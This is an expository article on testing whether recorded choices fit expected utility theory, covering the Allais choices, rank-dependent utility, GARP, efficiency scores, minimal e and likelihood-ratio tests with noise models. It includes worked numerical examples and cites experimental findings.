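# Testing whether choices fit expected utility, and how the verdict depends on the significance level

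## Expected utility and what a finite set of choices can show

Expected utility theory is the standard economic account of choice between risky options. An agent who follows it assigns each possible outcome a number, called a utility, and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. The agent then adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Economists use the theory both to describe how people choose and to prescribe how a rational person should choose. Tests of the theory concern the descriptive use. A researcher records the choices of an agent, human or not, and checks whether any set of utilities is consistent with them.

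### The formula and the axioms

Decision theorists use the word "lottery" for any option with known probabilities. If a lottery L yields the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and u(x) is the utility of outcome x, then its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose a fair coin toss pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and an agent's utility for a sum of money is its square root. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so this agent would give up the toss for any sure sum above $25, although the toss pays $50 on average. An agent whose utility equals the sum of money would give up the toss only for a sure sum of at least $50. Both agents maximise expected utility, because the theory leaves the utility function open. A researcher who sees someone choose a sure $30 over the toss therefore learns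 something about that person's utilities, but not yet whether the person maximises expected utility.

What gives the theory content is a result that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The philosopher Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, presents it with four main conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

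- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery leaves their ranking unchanged. If A is better than B, then a 30% chance of A and otherwise C is better than a 30% chance of B and otherwise C, whatever C may be.

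An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. Stefánsson adds a fifth condition that people often forget: two lotteries with the same final probabilities count as equally good, however many stages the chance process has.

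The axioms concern preferences, but a researcher sees only choices. Under revealed preference, an agent who picks one option when another was available reveals that the chosen one is at least as good. A finite list of choices tests some of the four axioms much better than others. No finite list can refute continuity by itself, because the researcher may never have offered the gamble that would be exactly as good as B. Completeness is almost as hard to refute. Someone who cannot compare two options still takes one when made to choose, and Stefánsson quotes the economist Itzhak Gilboa to the effect that completeness, read descriptively, is nearly true by definition. An inability to compare can show up only as inconsistent choices.

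Choices can show violations of transitivity more clearly. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered subjects five lotteries, running in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), he concluded that a significant number of subjects preferred each lottery to the next one down the list but preferred the last to the first. No assignment of utilities can produce such a cycle. On his account, subjects compared neighbouring lotteries by prize alone because the probabilities looked almost the same, and noticed the difference in probability only when comparing the first and last. Later researchers replicated the result, but they still dispute how strong the evidence for intransitive preference is.

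### The Allais choices

The best-known evidence against expected utility comes from the French economist Maurice Allais and does not depend on circular choices. In 1953 he asked people to imagine two separate choices, one between lotteries A and B and one between C and D.

| Lottery | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
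| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people choose A, the certain $1 million, over B, and D, the 10% chance of $5 million, over C. With the utility of nothing set to zero, preferring A to B means that u($1m) exceeds 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m), or, after subtracting the common term, that 0.11 × u($1m) exceeds 0.10 × u($5m). Preferring D to C means that 0.10 × u($5m) exceeds 0.11 × u($1m), so no utility function fits both preferences.

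The pattern violates only independence. A and B share an 89% chance of $1 million, and replacing that shared part with an 89% chance of nothing turns them into C and D. Independence requires the agent to ignore whatever the two lotteries share, so the swap should not change the ranking. The pattern contains no cycle, since the two choices have no lottery in common, and neither choice takes an option that is plainly worse. B offers a chance of a bigger prize than A but also a chance of nothing, and D offers a chance of a bigger prize than C but a slightly higher chance of nothing (90% against 89%).

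The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Tversky found the pattern in 17 of 29 subjects. Subjects who answered both questions by tossing a coin would show it about a quarter of the time, so carelessness alone is a poor explanation for the group's result. It could still explain the answers of any one of the 17, since two answers are too few to distinguish a settled preference from a slip.

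Some philosophers deny that the Allais choices conflict with expected utility. They argue that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is a worse outcome than simply getting nothing, because it brings disappointment. Stefánsson shows that the choices satisfy independence once the outcomes include this feeling. This is a somewhat plausible account of what people care about, but a researcher who may redefine the outcomes after seeing the choices can make almost any choices fit expected utility. That is a reason to fix the outcomes in advance, usually as sums of money. A test that rejects expected utility then rejects it only for utility over money.

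### How the theories nest

The Allais choices matter for testing because they show that an agent can violate expected utility and still satisfy weaker theories. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025), an experimental study of choice under risk, uses three models, each containing the next.

The widest requires only that the agent maximise some utility function over whole payoff plans, one that is continuous and increases with the payoffs. The agent's ranking of plans then has no cycles, but it may be odd. Suppose that a fair coin decides the payoff. Plan X pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, and plan Y pays $2 on heads and $1 on tails. An agent who counts a dollar on heads as worth ten on tails scores X at 13 and Y at 21, and so chooses Y. This agent is consistent, yet X is better by any reasonable standard, because heads and tails are equally likely and X offers the same chance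 of more than $1 and the only chance of more than $2.

The middle model rules this out by requiring choices to respect first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every payoff level, it is at least as likely to pay more than that level. X dominates Y, so an agent who fits the middle model takes X. Economists generally regard violations of dominance as mistakes rather than matters of taste.

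Expected utility is the narrowest of the three. Anyone who maximises the expected value of an increasing utility function respects dominance automatically, but the converse fails, and theorists have filled the gap with more permissive theories. The best known is rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin first proposed in 1982. Order the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ. The agent's value for the lottery is

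RDU(L) = u(x₁) + Σ [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] × w(probability of xᵢ or better),

where the sum runs from the second outcome to the last. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility at each step up, multiplied by a transformed probability of getting at least that far. The weighting function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. If w leaves every probability as it is, the formula reduces to expected utility. And since w always rises, shifting probability towards better outcomes never lowers the value, so the agent respects dominance.

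A suitable w produces the Allais choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that w must rise more between 99% and 100% than between 10% and 11%. As a made-up example, suppose nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 1.2, with w(0.10) = 0.18, w(0.11) = 0.19 and w(0.99) = 0.95. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.986, while C is worth 0.19 and D is worth 1.2 × 0.18 = 0.216. The agent therefore chooses A over B and D over C. With the same utilities but unweighted probabilities, B would beat A (1.01 to 1) and D would still beat C.

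A wider theory can never fit a set of choices worse than a narrower one nested inside it, so finding that rank-dependent utility fits better than expected utility is not informative by itself. The researcher has to decide how large a gain in fit is enough, whether the gain is measured by the gap between efficiency scores, which grade how nearly choices from budgets fit a theory, or by a likelihood-ratio statistic from a model with random error. Expected utility may also fail for reasons other than a violation of independence. Dembo and colleagues point out that experiments in Allais's tradition typically presume that subjects have a complete, transitive ordering and respect dominance. If that presumption is wrong for some subject, rank-dependent utility cannot explain the subject's choices either.

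### The vocabulary of hypothesis testing

Deciding how much misfit is too much is a statistical problem, and a coin example can introduce the terms. Suppose someone plans to toss a coin 20 times to test whether it is fair. The null hypothesis, which the tester keeps unless the data count strongly enough against it, is that heads and tails are equally likely. Before tossing the coin, the tester chooses a significance level, α, usually 0.05. This is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true.

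The coin lands heads 14 times. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives a result at least this lopsided: 14 or more heads, or 14 or more tails. It is 0.115, which is above 0.05, so the tester does not reject. With 15 heads the p-value would have been 0.041, and the tester would have rejected. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress the difference between α and the p-value, which people often confuse. The tester sets α in advance as part of the design and calculates the p-value from the data.

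The result does not show that the coin is fair. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time would give 14 heads in 20 tosses on average, so the data fit that biased coin better than they fit a fair one. Greenland and colleagues explain that a large p-value means only that the data are not unusual under the hypothesis, and that the same data may be no more unusual under many others. The p-value of 0.115 is also not the probability that the coin is fair, because the tester computed it by assuming that the coin is fair.

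How much evidence a failure to reject provides depends on the test's power, the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. Suppose we test whether a coin is fair at α = 0.05. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a test with 20 tosses has a power of about 42%, so it would miss this quite severe bias more often than not. With 100 tosses the power is about 98%, and a failure to reject would be good evidence against a bias of that size. It would still be little evidence against a bias as small as 52% heads.

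A rejection must also be interpreted carefully. The p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, for instance that one coin toss does not influence the next, and a small p-value does not show which assumption failed. Tests of choice require stronger assumptions than tests of coins. The researcher usually assumes that the agent's tastes stay the same during the session, that the agent has understood the stated probabilities, and that errors follow a particular pattern. Where expected utility is the null hypothesis, an agent can pass because it maximises expected utility, because the researcher asked too few questions, or because the questions were so easy that they could not distinguish the theories.

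### Exact fit, fit up to noise, and maximisation in general

People who report that an agent "is consistent with expected utility" may be making any of three claims, each of which requires different evidence.

Recorded choices fit expected utility exactly if there is a utility function for which every one of them maximises expected utility. Whether they do depends on those choices alone. The test involves no probability or significance level, and a researcher can in principle settle it by calculation. One mistaken click in fifty choices can rule out an exact fit, and Dembo and colleagues note that real choices almost always contain some error, because people optimise badly or carry out a good decision imprecisely.

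Choices fit expected utility up to noise if they differ from an expected-utility maximiser's choices only as ordinary error would make them differ. To test this, a researcher needs a noise model, which is an assumption about how actual choices depart from those a theory prescribes, and a cutoff for how much departure to attribute to error. The researcher chooses both, so the share of people who count as expected-utility maximisers can fall from nearly everyone to almost no one as the allowance for error gets stricter.

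The third claim is that the agent maximises expected utility over all lotteries, including those it has never faced. This is what the axioms describe, since they apply to all lotteries, but a finite record cannot entail it. The rank-dependent agent of the worked example takes A over B. That choice alone is consistent with expected utility, for example with u($5m) at 1.05 instead of 1.2, and only the agent's answer to the second question reveals the violation. Conversely, an agent who does maximise expected utility but sometimes presses the wrong button will fail the exact test if the record is long enough.

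## Tests on budget choices without a noise model

A choice from a budget gives a researcher infinitely many comparisons, while a choice between two lotteries, as in Allais's questions, gives only one. In the usual experiment, exactly one of two states will occur, such as a coin landing heads or tails. The subject spends a budget on payoffs for the two states. Each dollar paid in state 1 costs p₁ and each dollar paid in state 2 costs p₂, so a bundle (x₁, x₂), which pays x₁ in state 1 and x₂ in state 2, costs p₁x₁ + p₂x₂. The subject sees the affordable bundles on a screen, clicks on one, and then faces new prices. The economist Syngjoo Choi and colleagues ran a well-known version in 2007 with 50 choices per subject. Later experiments have often used 22 or 25.

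Researchers can analyse budget choices without a noise model by calculating whether they fit a theory exactly and, if not, how much the budgets or prices would have to change for the choices to fit.

### Cycles and GARP

Suppose an agent picks the bundle (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). At the first prices, (2, 4) costs 2 + 8 = 10, while (4, 2) costs 4 + 4 = 8. The agent could have bought (4, 2) and had money left over. An agent who always wants more money would choose (2, 4) instead only if it were strictly better. At the second prices, (4, 2) costs 10 and (2, 4) costs 8, so the same reasoning implies that (4, 2) is strictly better, and no ranking of bundles can satisfy both conditions.

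The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles of any length. When an agent chooses a bundle, it is revealed at least as good as any bundle that costs no more at that time, and strictly better than any that costs less. If a chain of these comparisons leads from bundle A to bundle B, GARP requires that A cost at least as much as B when the agent chose B. GARP allows a cycle of purely weak comparisons, because the agent may be indifferent among all the bundles in it.

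It is easy to see that anyone who maximises a utility function satisfies GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse: if a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP, some well-behaved utility function makes every one of them optimal. His proof turns the search for a function into a search for two numbers per choice, a utility level U and a positive value of money λ, such that for every pair of choices s and t

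U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

In the cycle above, each bundle costs 2 less than the other at the prices where the other was chosen. The two conditions are therefore U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive λ₁ and λ₂.

An agent who picks (6, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (10, 1) at prices (4, 5) satisfies GARP. At the first prices, (6, 2) costs 10 and (10, 1) costs 12, so the agent could not afford (10, 1). At the second, (10, 1) costs 45 and (6, 2) costs 34, so the agent could have bought (6, 2). The choices therefore reveal a preference for (10, 1) over (6, 2) but not the reverse. The numbers U₁ = 0, U₂ = 15, λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 1 satisfy Afriat's conditions and give a utility function that fits the choices, the smaller of 10x₁ + 20x₂ − 100 and 4x₁ + 5x₂ − 30. Its value is 0 at (6, 2) and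 15 at (10, 1), and no affordable bundle has a higher value in either case.

### The efficiency score

Few people satisfy GARP exactly over many choices. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, reanalysed Choi's 2007 data on 93 Berkeley undergraduates and found that only 16 did. *Are consumers rational?* describes the critical cost-efficiency index, which Afriat proposed in 1972, as the most popular measure in applied work for grading the rest.

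To calculate it, the researcher shrinks every budget to the same fraction of its original size and counts a bundle as revealed worse only if the agent could have bought it from the shrunken budget. The score is the largest fraction at which the choices fit. In the two-choice cycle, each rejected bundle costs 8, so shrinking the budgets from 10 to 9 changes nothing. At 8, each rejected bundle costs the whole budget, so both comparisons become weak and the agent might be indifferent. The score is therefore 0.8. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, interprets the shortfall from 1 as waste, so an agent with this score behaves like a utility maximiser who may waste up to 20% of the budget at each choice.

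A cycle disappears when one of its links breaks. If the rejected bundle had cost 8 in one choice and 9.5 in the other, the score would have been 0.95, no matter how wasteful the first choice looked. Because one fraction applies to all budgets, a single cycle can determine the score of someone who chose consistently in every other round. The economist Hal Varian proposed multiplying each budget by its own fraction and keeping the fractions as close to 1 as possible. This gives more information about which choices cause the inconsistency, but Polisson and colleagues note that it is much harder to compute.

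A score of 1 does not guarantee an exact fit. Suppose an agent picks (5, 5) at prices (1, 1) and (4, 6) at prices (1, 2). Both bundles cost 10 at the first prices, while at the second, (4, 6) costs 16 and (5, 5) costs 15. The choices violate GARP, but shrinking the budgets by any amount removes the violation, so the score is 1. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) finds that many standard indices fail in this way to separate perfect from imperfect fit, but that they are "essentially accurate" in a sense it makes precise.

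### What the narrower theories add

GARP does not use probabilities. Suppose the two states are equally likely and the agent knows it. The choice of (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) then looks odd even without the second choice. The bundle (4, 2) gives the same even chance of $2 or $4 and costs 8 instead of 10. For the full 10, the agent could have bought (5, 2.5), which first-order stochastically dominates (2, 4). The choice of (2, 4) alone does not violate GARP, because one choice cannot form a cycle. But it scores only 0.8 for utility functions that respect dominance, because the budget has to shrink from 10 to 8 before the agent can no longer afford anything better than (2, 4).

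With two equally likely states, a utility function respects dominance exactly when it increases in both payoffs and gives a bundle and its mirror image the same value. In 2017, Hiroki Nishimura, Efe Ok and John Quah published a test for such functions that resembles GARP but treats bundles with the same payoff distribution as equally good. The choices (6, 2) and (10, 1) also pass this test. In both, the agent bought more of the cheaper payoff. When the agent chose (6, 2), prices were (1, 2) and the budget was 10. The mirror images (2, 6) and (1, 10) cost 14 and 21 at those prices, so the choice doesn't reveal a preference for (6, 2) over (10, 1).

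Yet no expected-utility maximiser with a concave utility function would make these two choices. Concavity means that an extra dollar adds less utility, or at least no more, the more dollars the agent already has, and in expected utility theory it amounts to risk aversion. Write u′(x) for the utility that a small extra sum adds at payoff x. At the best bundle, shifting a little money from one state to the other must not help. With equal probabilities, this means that the ratio of the two marginal utilities equals the ratio of the prices:

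- from (6, 2) at prices (1, 2), u′(6)/u′(2) = 1/2;
- from (10, 1) at prices (4, 5), u′(10)/u′(1) = 4/5.

Concavity requires u′(10) ≤ u′(6) and u′(1) ≥ u′(2). The second ratio therefore cannot exceed the first, but the second is 4/5 and the first is 1/2. Kinks in the utility function would not remove this contradiction, because the slopes on either side of a kink must obey the same ordering.

The argument covers only concave utility functions. Expected utility theory also permits non-concave ones, and a person who likes some gambles may have one. The researcher therefore has to check non-concave functions separately. This step is unnecessary for GARP, because whenever some utility function over bundles fits the choices, a concave one fits too. Here, the grid method described below shows that a non-concave function fits expected utility to the choices.

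Other choices rule out expected utility whatever the shape of u. The following example applies a general recipe from Polisson and colleagues to made-up numbers. An agent picks (10, 10) at prices (1, 2), (12, 12) at prices (2, 1) and (9, 16) at prices (5, 2). In the first choice, (12, 9) cost the same as (10, 10), so 2u(10) ≥ u(12) + u(9). In the second, (10, 16) cost the same as (12, 12), so 2u(12) ≥ u(10) + u(16). Adding these inequalities and cancelling gives u(10) + u(12) ≥ u(9) + u(16). But in the third choice, (10, 12) cost 74 and (9, 16) cost 77, so u(9) + u(16) > u(10) + u(12), which contradicts the previous inequality.

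A rank-dependent agent can make all three choices if it gives the lower payoff a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2, whichever state it comes in. With a strictly concave u, this agent keeps the payoffs equal as long as neither price is more than twice the other, which explains the first two choices. At prices (5, 2) the agent chooses unequal payoffs, and (9, 16) is optimal if u′(9) is 1.25 times u′(16). Since rank-dependent utility respects dominance, the three choices also pass the dominance test and GARP.

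### Four tests of expected utility

Economists have several ways to run such checks on any number of choices. Richard Green and Sanjay Srivastava published a test in 1986. In *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization* (2014), Kubler, Selden and Wei simplified it for the case where money is the only good. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito extended the approach in 2015 to cases where the researcher does not know the agents' beliefs, and Polisson and colleagues dropped the assumption of risk aversion.

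| Test | Utility function | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Green and Srivastava | Concave | Known, the same in every choice |
| Kubler and colleagues | Strictly concave | Known, may differ between choices |
| Echenique and Saito | Concave | Unknown, inferred from the choices |
| Polisson and colleagues | Any increasing function | Known, with a search over probabilities if they are not |

Green and Srivastava's conditions resemble Afriat's, but they apply to the payoff in each state instead of to whole bundles, and they divide each price by the probability of its state. The researcher still has to find unknown utility levels and values of money. Kubler and colleagues eliminate these unknowns. For each ordered pair of choices, they compare every payoff in the first with each smaller payoff in the second, divide the probability-adjusted price of the larger payoff by that of the smaller, and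 keep the largest quotient. They then multiply these quotients around each cycle of choices. Risk-averse expected utility fits the choices if and only if every product is below 1.

The pair (6, 2) and (10, 1) fails the test. The larger first payoff, 10, has a price of 4, and the smaller, 6, has a price of 1, so the quotient is 4. The larger second payoff, 2, has a price of 2, and the smaller, 1, has a price of 5, so the quotient is 2/5. Their product is 1.6, which exceeds 1. Loosely, the agent bought more where the price was higher, once the two choices are put on a common scale.

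When the probabilities are unknown, expected utility rules out fewer choices. A single choice of (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) no longer counts against it, because the agent may think state 2 is more likely. Also choosing (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) would contradict that belief. Echenique and Saito's test checks whether one set of probabilities and one concave utility function can explain all the choices. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, applied it to students and to a general sample of American adults who chose without being told the odds. Most subjects passed GARP, but the vast majority failed the test of expected utility. The experimenters also tried a more permissive theory, in which a cautious agent considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the worst one, but it accounted for only one additional subject.

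All three of these tests reject a risk-loving expected-utility maximiser along with everyone else who fails. The grid method of Polisson and colleagues avoids this. List every payoff that the agent ever chose in any state, add zero, and form all bundles whose payoffs are on the list. For (6, 2) and (10, 1) the payoffs are 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10. The researcher then looks for an increasing set of utilities for these five amounts such that each chosen bundle is at least as good as every affordable bundle on the grid, and strictly better than those that cost less than the budget. After removing comparisons that follow from others, two remain:

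- u(6) + u(2) ≥ u(10) + u(0), because (10, 0) cost exactly 10 in the first choice;
- u(10) + u(1) > u(6) + u(2), because (6, 2) cost less than the budget in the second.

Utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5 and 7 for the five amounts satisfy both. They are not concave, since utility rises by 1 from $2 to $6 but by 2 from $6 to $10.

Checking the 25 bundles on the grid is enough, even though each budget contains infinitely many, because the utility function can be almost flat between the listed amounts and rise steeply just before each one. A bundle off the grid is then worth barely more than the grid bundle obtained by rounding its payoffs down, which is also affordable. Polisson and colleagues prove that a solution on the grid always extends to a continuous, increasing function for all amounts. Such a function may be a strange description of anyone's tastes, so passing the grid test is weaker evidence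 for textbook expected utility than passing a test that requires concavity.

### Scores for people

The grid method also works on budgets that the researcher has shrunk, so it yields efficiency scores for both expected utility and rank-dependent utility. Polisson and colleagues calculated these scores for the 93 Berkeley students. The two states were equally likely for 47 students, and one state was twice as likely as the other for the remaining 46. The table gives the percentage of students who passed at each of three cutoffs.

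| Theory | Equal odds: 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 | Unequal odds: 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any utility function (GARP) | 81 | 68 | 26 | 80 | 63 | 9 |
| Respects dominance | 64 | 49 | 2 | 72 | 57 | 7 |
| Rank-dependent utility | 64 | 49 | 2 | 72 | 52 | 4 |
| Expected utility | 64 | 38 | 2 | 39 | 26 | 2 |
| Expected utility, concave | 49 | 21 | 0 | 24 | 11 | 0 |

With equal odds and a cutoff of 0.90, every student who respects dominance also fits expected utility, so rank-dependent utility explains nobody further. At 0.95, five students fit rank-dependent utility but not expected utility. With unequal odds, 15 of the 46 students do so even at 0.90. The apparent usefulness of rank-dependent utility therefore depends on the probabilities the experimenter used as well as the cutoff.

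Polisson and colleagues simulated random choices, kept those that respected dominance at the given cutoff, and tested them for expected utility. With equal odds, 13% passed at 0.90 and about 1% at 0.95. With unequal odds, practically none passed. The students' pass rates are much higher, so a lenient test does not explain them. Expected utility still fits the students' choices only approximately, and for many of them the approximation is poor. The expected-utility score was more than 0.05 below the GARP score for 17 of the 47 students with equal odds and for 30 of the 46 with unequal odds.

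### Measuring the distance in prices

An efficiency score moves budget lines inwards without changing their slope. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, argue that this is the wrong adjustment for expected utility, because the theory concerns the relation between relative prices and marginal utilities. They propose changing the slope instead.

Echenique and colleagues' measure, minimal e, assumes an agent who maximises expected utility with a single concave utility function but may misperceive prices. In each choice, the perceived relative price of the two payoffs may differ from the true one by a factor of at most 1 + e. Minimal e is the smallest e that makes all the choices optimal, so a value of 0 means an exact fit with risk-averse expected utility. The agent could instead misjudge the odds of the two states, or experience random shocks to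 the utility of each state. Echenique and colleagues prove that minimal e is the same under all three interpretations.

The true relative prices for (6, 2) and (10, 1) are 1/2 and 4/5, but concavity requires the second perceived price to be no higher than the first. The smallest distortion that satisfies this raises 1/2 and lowers 4/5 by the same factor until they are equal. That factor is the square root of 1.6, or about 1.26, so the minimal e is about 0.26, and the agent behaves as if both relative prices were about 0.63.

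Echenique and colleagues applied the measure to three large online experiments, one in the Netherlands and two in the United States, each with 25 budgets and equal odds. Of the 3,724 subjects, five made choices that fitted expected utility exactly. Among the rest, the median value was 2.73 in the Dutch experiment and 2.53 and 2.09 in the American ones. A value of 2.73 means that a subject's choices fit expected utility only if the subject misjudged some relative price by a factor of at least about 3.7.

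These figures look worse than they are, because the measure depends on each subject's worst choice and on how steep the budgets were. In one of the American experiments, all subjects saw the same budgets, including one on which the first payoff cost about 4.6 times as much as the second. Anyone who bought more of the first payoff than of the second on that budget has a minimal e of at least 3.59, and 172 subjects had exactly that value. Younger subjects, those in work and those with higher cognitive scores were closer to expected utility. The general pattern of correlations did not change when the measure was recalculated without each subject's one or two worst choices.

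Minimal e and the ordinary efficiency score agree only weakly. Their rank correlations were −0.18, −0.11 and −0.35 in the three experiments, negative because a better fit means a higher score but a lower e. Among subjects with a perfect GARP score, minimal e varied as much as in the whole sample, partly because GARP does not penalise dominated choices and many of these subjects had made at least one. But minimal e often disagrees even with the efficiency score for expected utility, which does penalise dominated choices.

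Two choices can have the same minimal e but different efficiency scores. Suppose the prices are (1, 2), the odds are equal, and an agent chooses either (2, 4) or (3.3, 3.35). Both cost 10, and both include more of the more expensive payoff. To explain either choice, the agent must see the two prices as equal, a distortion by a factor of 2, so minimal e is 1 for both. But the mirror image of (3.3, 3.35) costs 9.95, which gives an efficiency score of 0.995, against 0.8 for (2, 4). Echenique and colleagues found a real subject whose choices all lay close to equal payoffs, with an expected-utility score of 1 and a large minimal e. The efficiency score seems the better guide for most practical purposes, since this subject lost hardly anything, but minimal e is the better guide to whether the subject responds to prices as a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would.

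The disagreement is limited in the other direction. If every perceived relative price is within a factor of 1 + e of the true one, the chosen bundle must be at least as good as anything that costs no more than 1/(1 + e) of the budget, so the expected-utility score must be at least 1/(1 + e). A minimal e of 0.05 guarantees a score of at least 0.95. At the median values of e in the three experiments, the guaranteed minimum is only about 0.3, which rules out almost nothing.

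### Where 0.90 and 0.95 come from

No theorem determines the cutoff for the efficiency score. In a footnote to *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, Varian (1990) writes that how small a departure from optimal behaviour must be to count as small depends on the problem, but that 5%, the "magic number" of significance tests, is probably a reasonable choice. In his other article of that year, he adopts 95% efficiency "perhaps for sentimental reasons". In *Goodness-of-Fit*, he uses 0.90 only to illustrate what an efficiency level means. Later researchers, including Polisson and colleagues, have often reported results at both 0.90 and 0.95.

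How much the choice of cutoff matters depends on the data. Varian calculated scores for 38 long-term patients in a psychiatric hospital who earned tokens for work and spent them on goods such as cigarettes and candy. The experimenters doubled and halved prices over seven weeks. Twenty-nine patients satisfied GARP exactly, 34 scored at least 0.95 and 37 at least 0.90. But among the Berkeley students with equal odds, raising the cutoff from 0.90 to 0.95 reduces the share consistent with expected utility from a clear majority to a minority.

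The 5% implied by a cutoff of 0.95 is a share of the budget, whereas a significance level of 0.05 is a probability of error, which cannot be fixed without a noise model. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility except that, in each round, they have a 2% chance of slipping and picking a bundle whose mirror image is more than 5% cheaper. With equal odds, one such slip is enough to bring the expected-utility score below 0.95. The agent therefore has a 40% probability of failing the cutoff over 25 rounds and a 64% probability over 50 rounds. An agent who never slips that badly passes regardless of the number of rounds. Polisson and colleagues make the related point that, other things being equal, pass rates should be higher when subjects make fewer choices.

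Varian chose to measure waste because he considered exact optimisation an uninteresting hypothesis. Given enough data, a conventional significance test will reject it even if the departures are trivial, whereas he thought that for most purposes it matters whether they are economically large. On that view, a cutoff is a judgement about how much waste to tolerate, and a researcher can defend 0.90 for one purpose and 0.99 for another. But the researcher cannot tell from either cutoff how often the test would wrongly reject someone who maximises expected utility with occasional errors.

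## Tests that fit a noisy model of choice

Other tests, unlike efficiency scores, start from an explicit assumption about how mistakes arise. Most of them use choices between pairs of lotteries. When experimenters ask the same question twice, subjects often change 15% to 30% of their answers, so the researcher treats each answer as partly random and assumes that the subject is more likely to choose the lottery with the higher value. The test compares how probable the recorded answers are under expected utility and under a wider theory that contains it.

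### From utilities to the probability of a choice

Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, describe a typical set-up. They use a utility function with one unknown number, r:

U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r), or ln x if r = 1.

A positive r means risk aversion, zero means indifference to risk, and a negative r means a liking for it. An agent who values money by its square root has an r of 0.5. For any r, the researcher can calculate the expected utilities of the left and right lotteries in a pair, EU_L and EU_R. The noise model turns the difference into a probability:

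P(agent chooses right) = Φ[(EU_R − EU_L) / (ν × μ)].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability and zero into one half. The term ν is the gap between the utilities of the best and worst prizes in the pair. Dividing by it puts all pairs on the same scale, a correction proposed by Nathaniel Wilcox. The remaining unknown, μ, is the amount of noise. When μ is close to zero, the agent almost always picks the better lottery, and when it is very large, the agent picks each lottery with probability close to one half. Economists call this Fechner noise, after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner.

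Suppose the square-root agent chooses between a sure $30 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. On a scale where $100 has utility 1, the sure $30 is worth 0.548 and the toss 0.5. The agent picks the toss 17% of the time when μ is 0.05, 32% when μ is 0.1, and 46% when μ is 0.5.

To measure the fit, the researcher takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each option the person chose, and adds these up. The total is the log-likelihood, and a total closer to zero means a better fit. At μ = 0.1, a choice of the sure $30 adds ln 0.68, or −0.38, and a choice of the toss adds ln 0.32, or −1.15. A model that gave each option a probability of one half would total −69.3 over 100 choices. A computer searches for the r and μ that give the highest total, and that maximum is the log-likelihood of expected utility for this person.

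The researcher then fits rank-dependent utility in the same way, with weighted probabilities in place of the stated ones. Harrison and Swarthout use three weighting functions:

- the power function, w(p) = p^γ;
- the inverse-S function, w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1−p)^γ]^(1/γ);
- the Prelec function, w(p) = exp[−η(−ln p)^φ], after the economist Drazen Prelec.

The power function makes an agent pessimistic (γ above 1) or optimistic (γ below 1) about all probabilities. The inverse-S function with γ below 1 gives extra weight to the best and worst outcomes. The Prelec function can take either shape. If γ is 1 in the first two functions, or η and φ are both 1 in the third, w(p) equals p and the model reduces to expected utility. The weighting can change the predictions a lot. With the inverse-S function and γ = 0.7, the weight on winning the coin toss drops from 0.5 to 0.457, and the square-root agent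 with μ = 0.1 picks the toss only 18% of the time.

### The likelihood-ratio test

The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from the wider model's extra parameter or two:

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood of rank-dependent utility − log-likelihood of expected utility).

If the agent maximises expected utility and the rest of the model is right, the extra parameters fit only noise. With enough choices, the statistic then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of restrictions that reduce the wider model to expected utility, which is one for the power and inverse-S functions and two for the Prelec function. The researcher rejects expected utility if the statistic exceeds the critical value for the chosen α.

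| Restrictions | α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.71 | 3.84 | 6.63 |
| Two | 4.61 | 5.99 | 9.21 |

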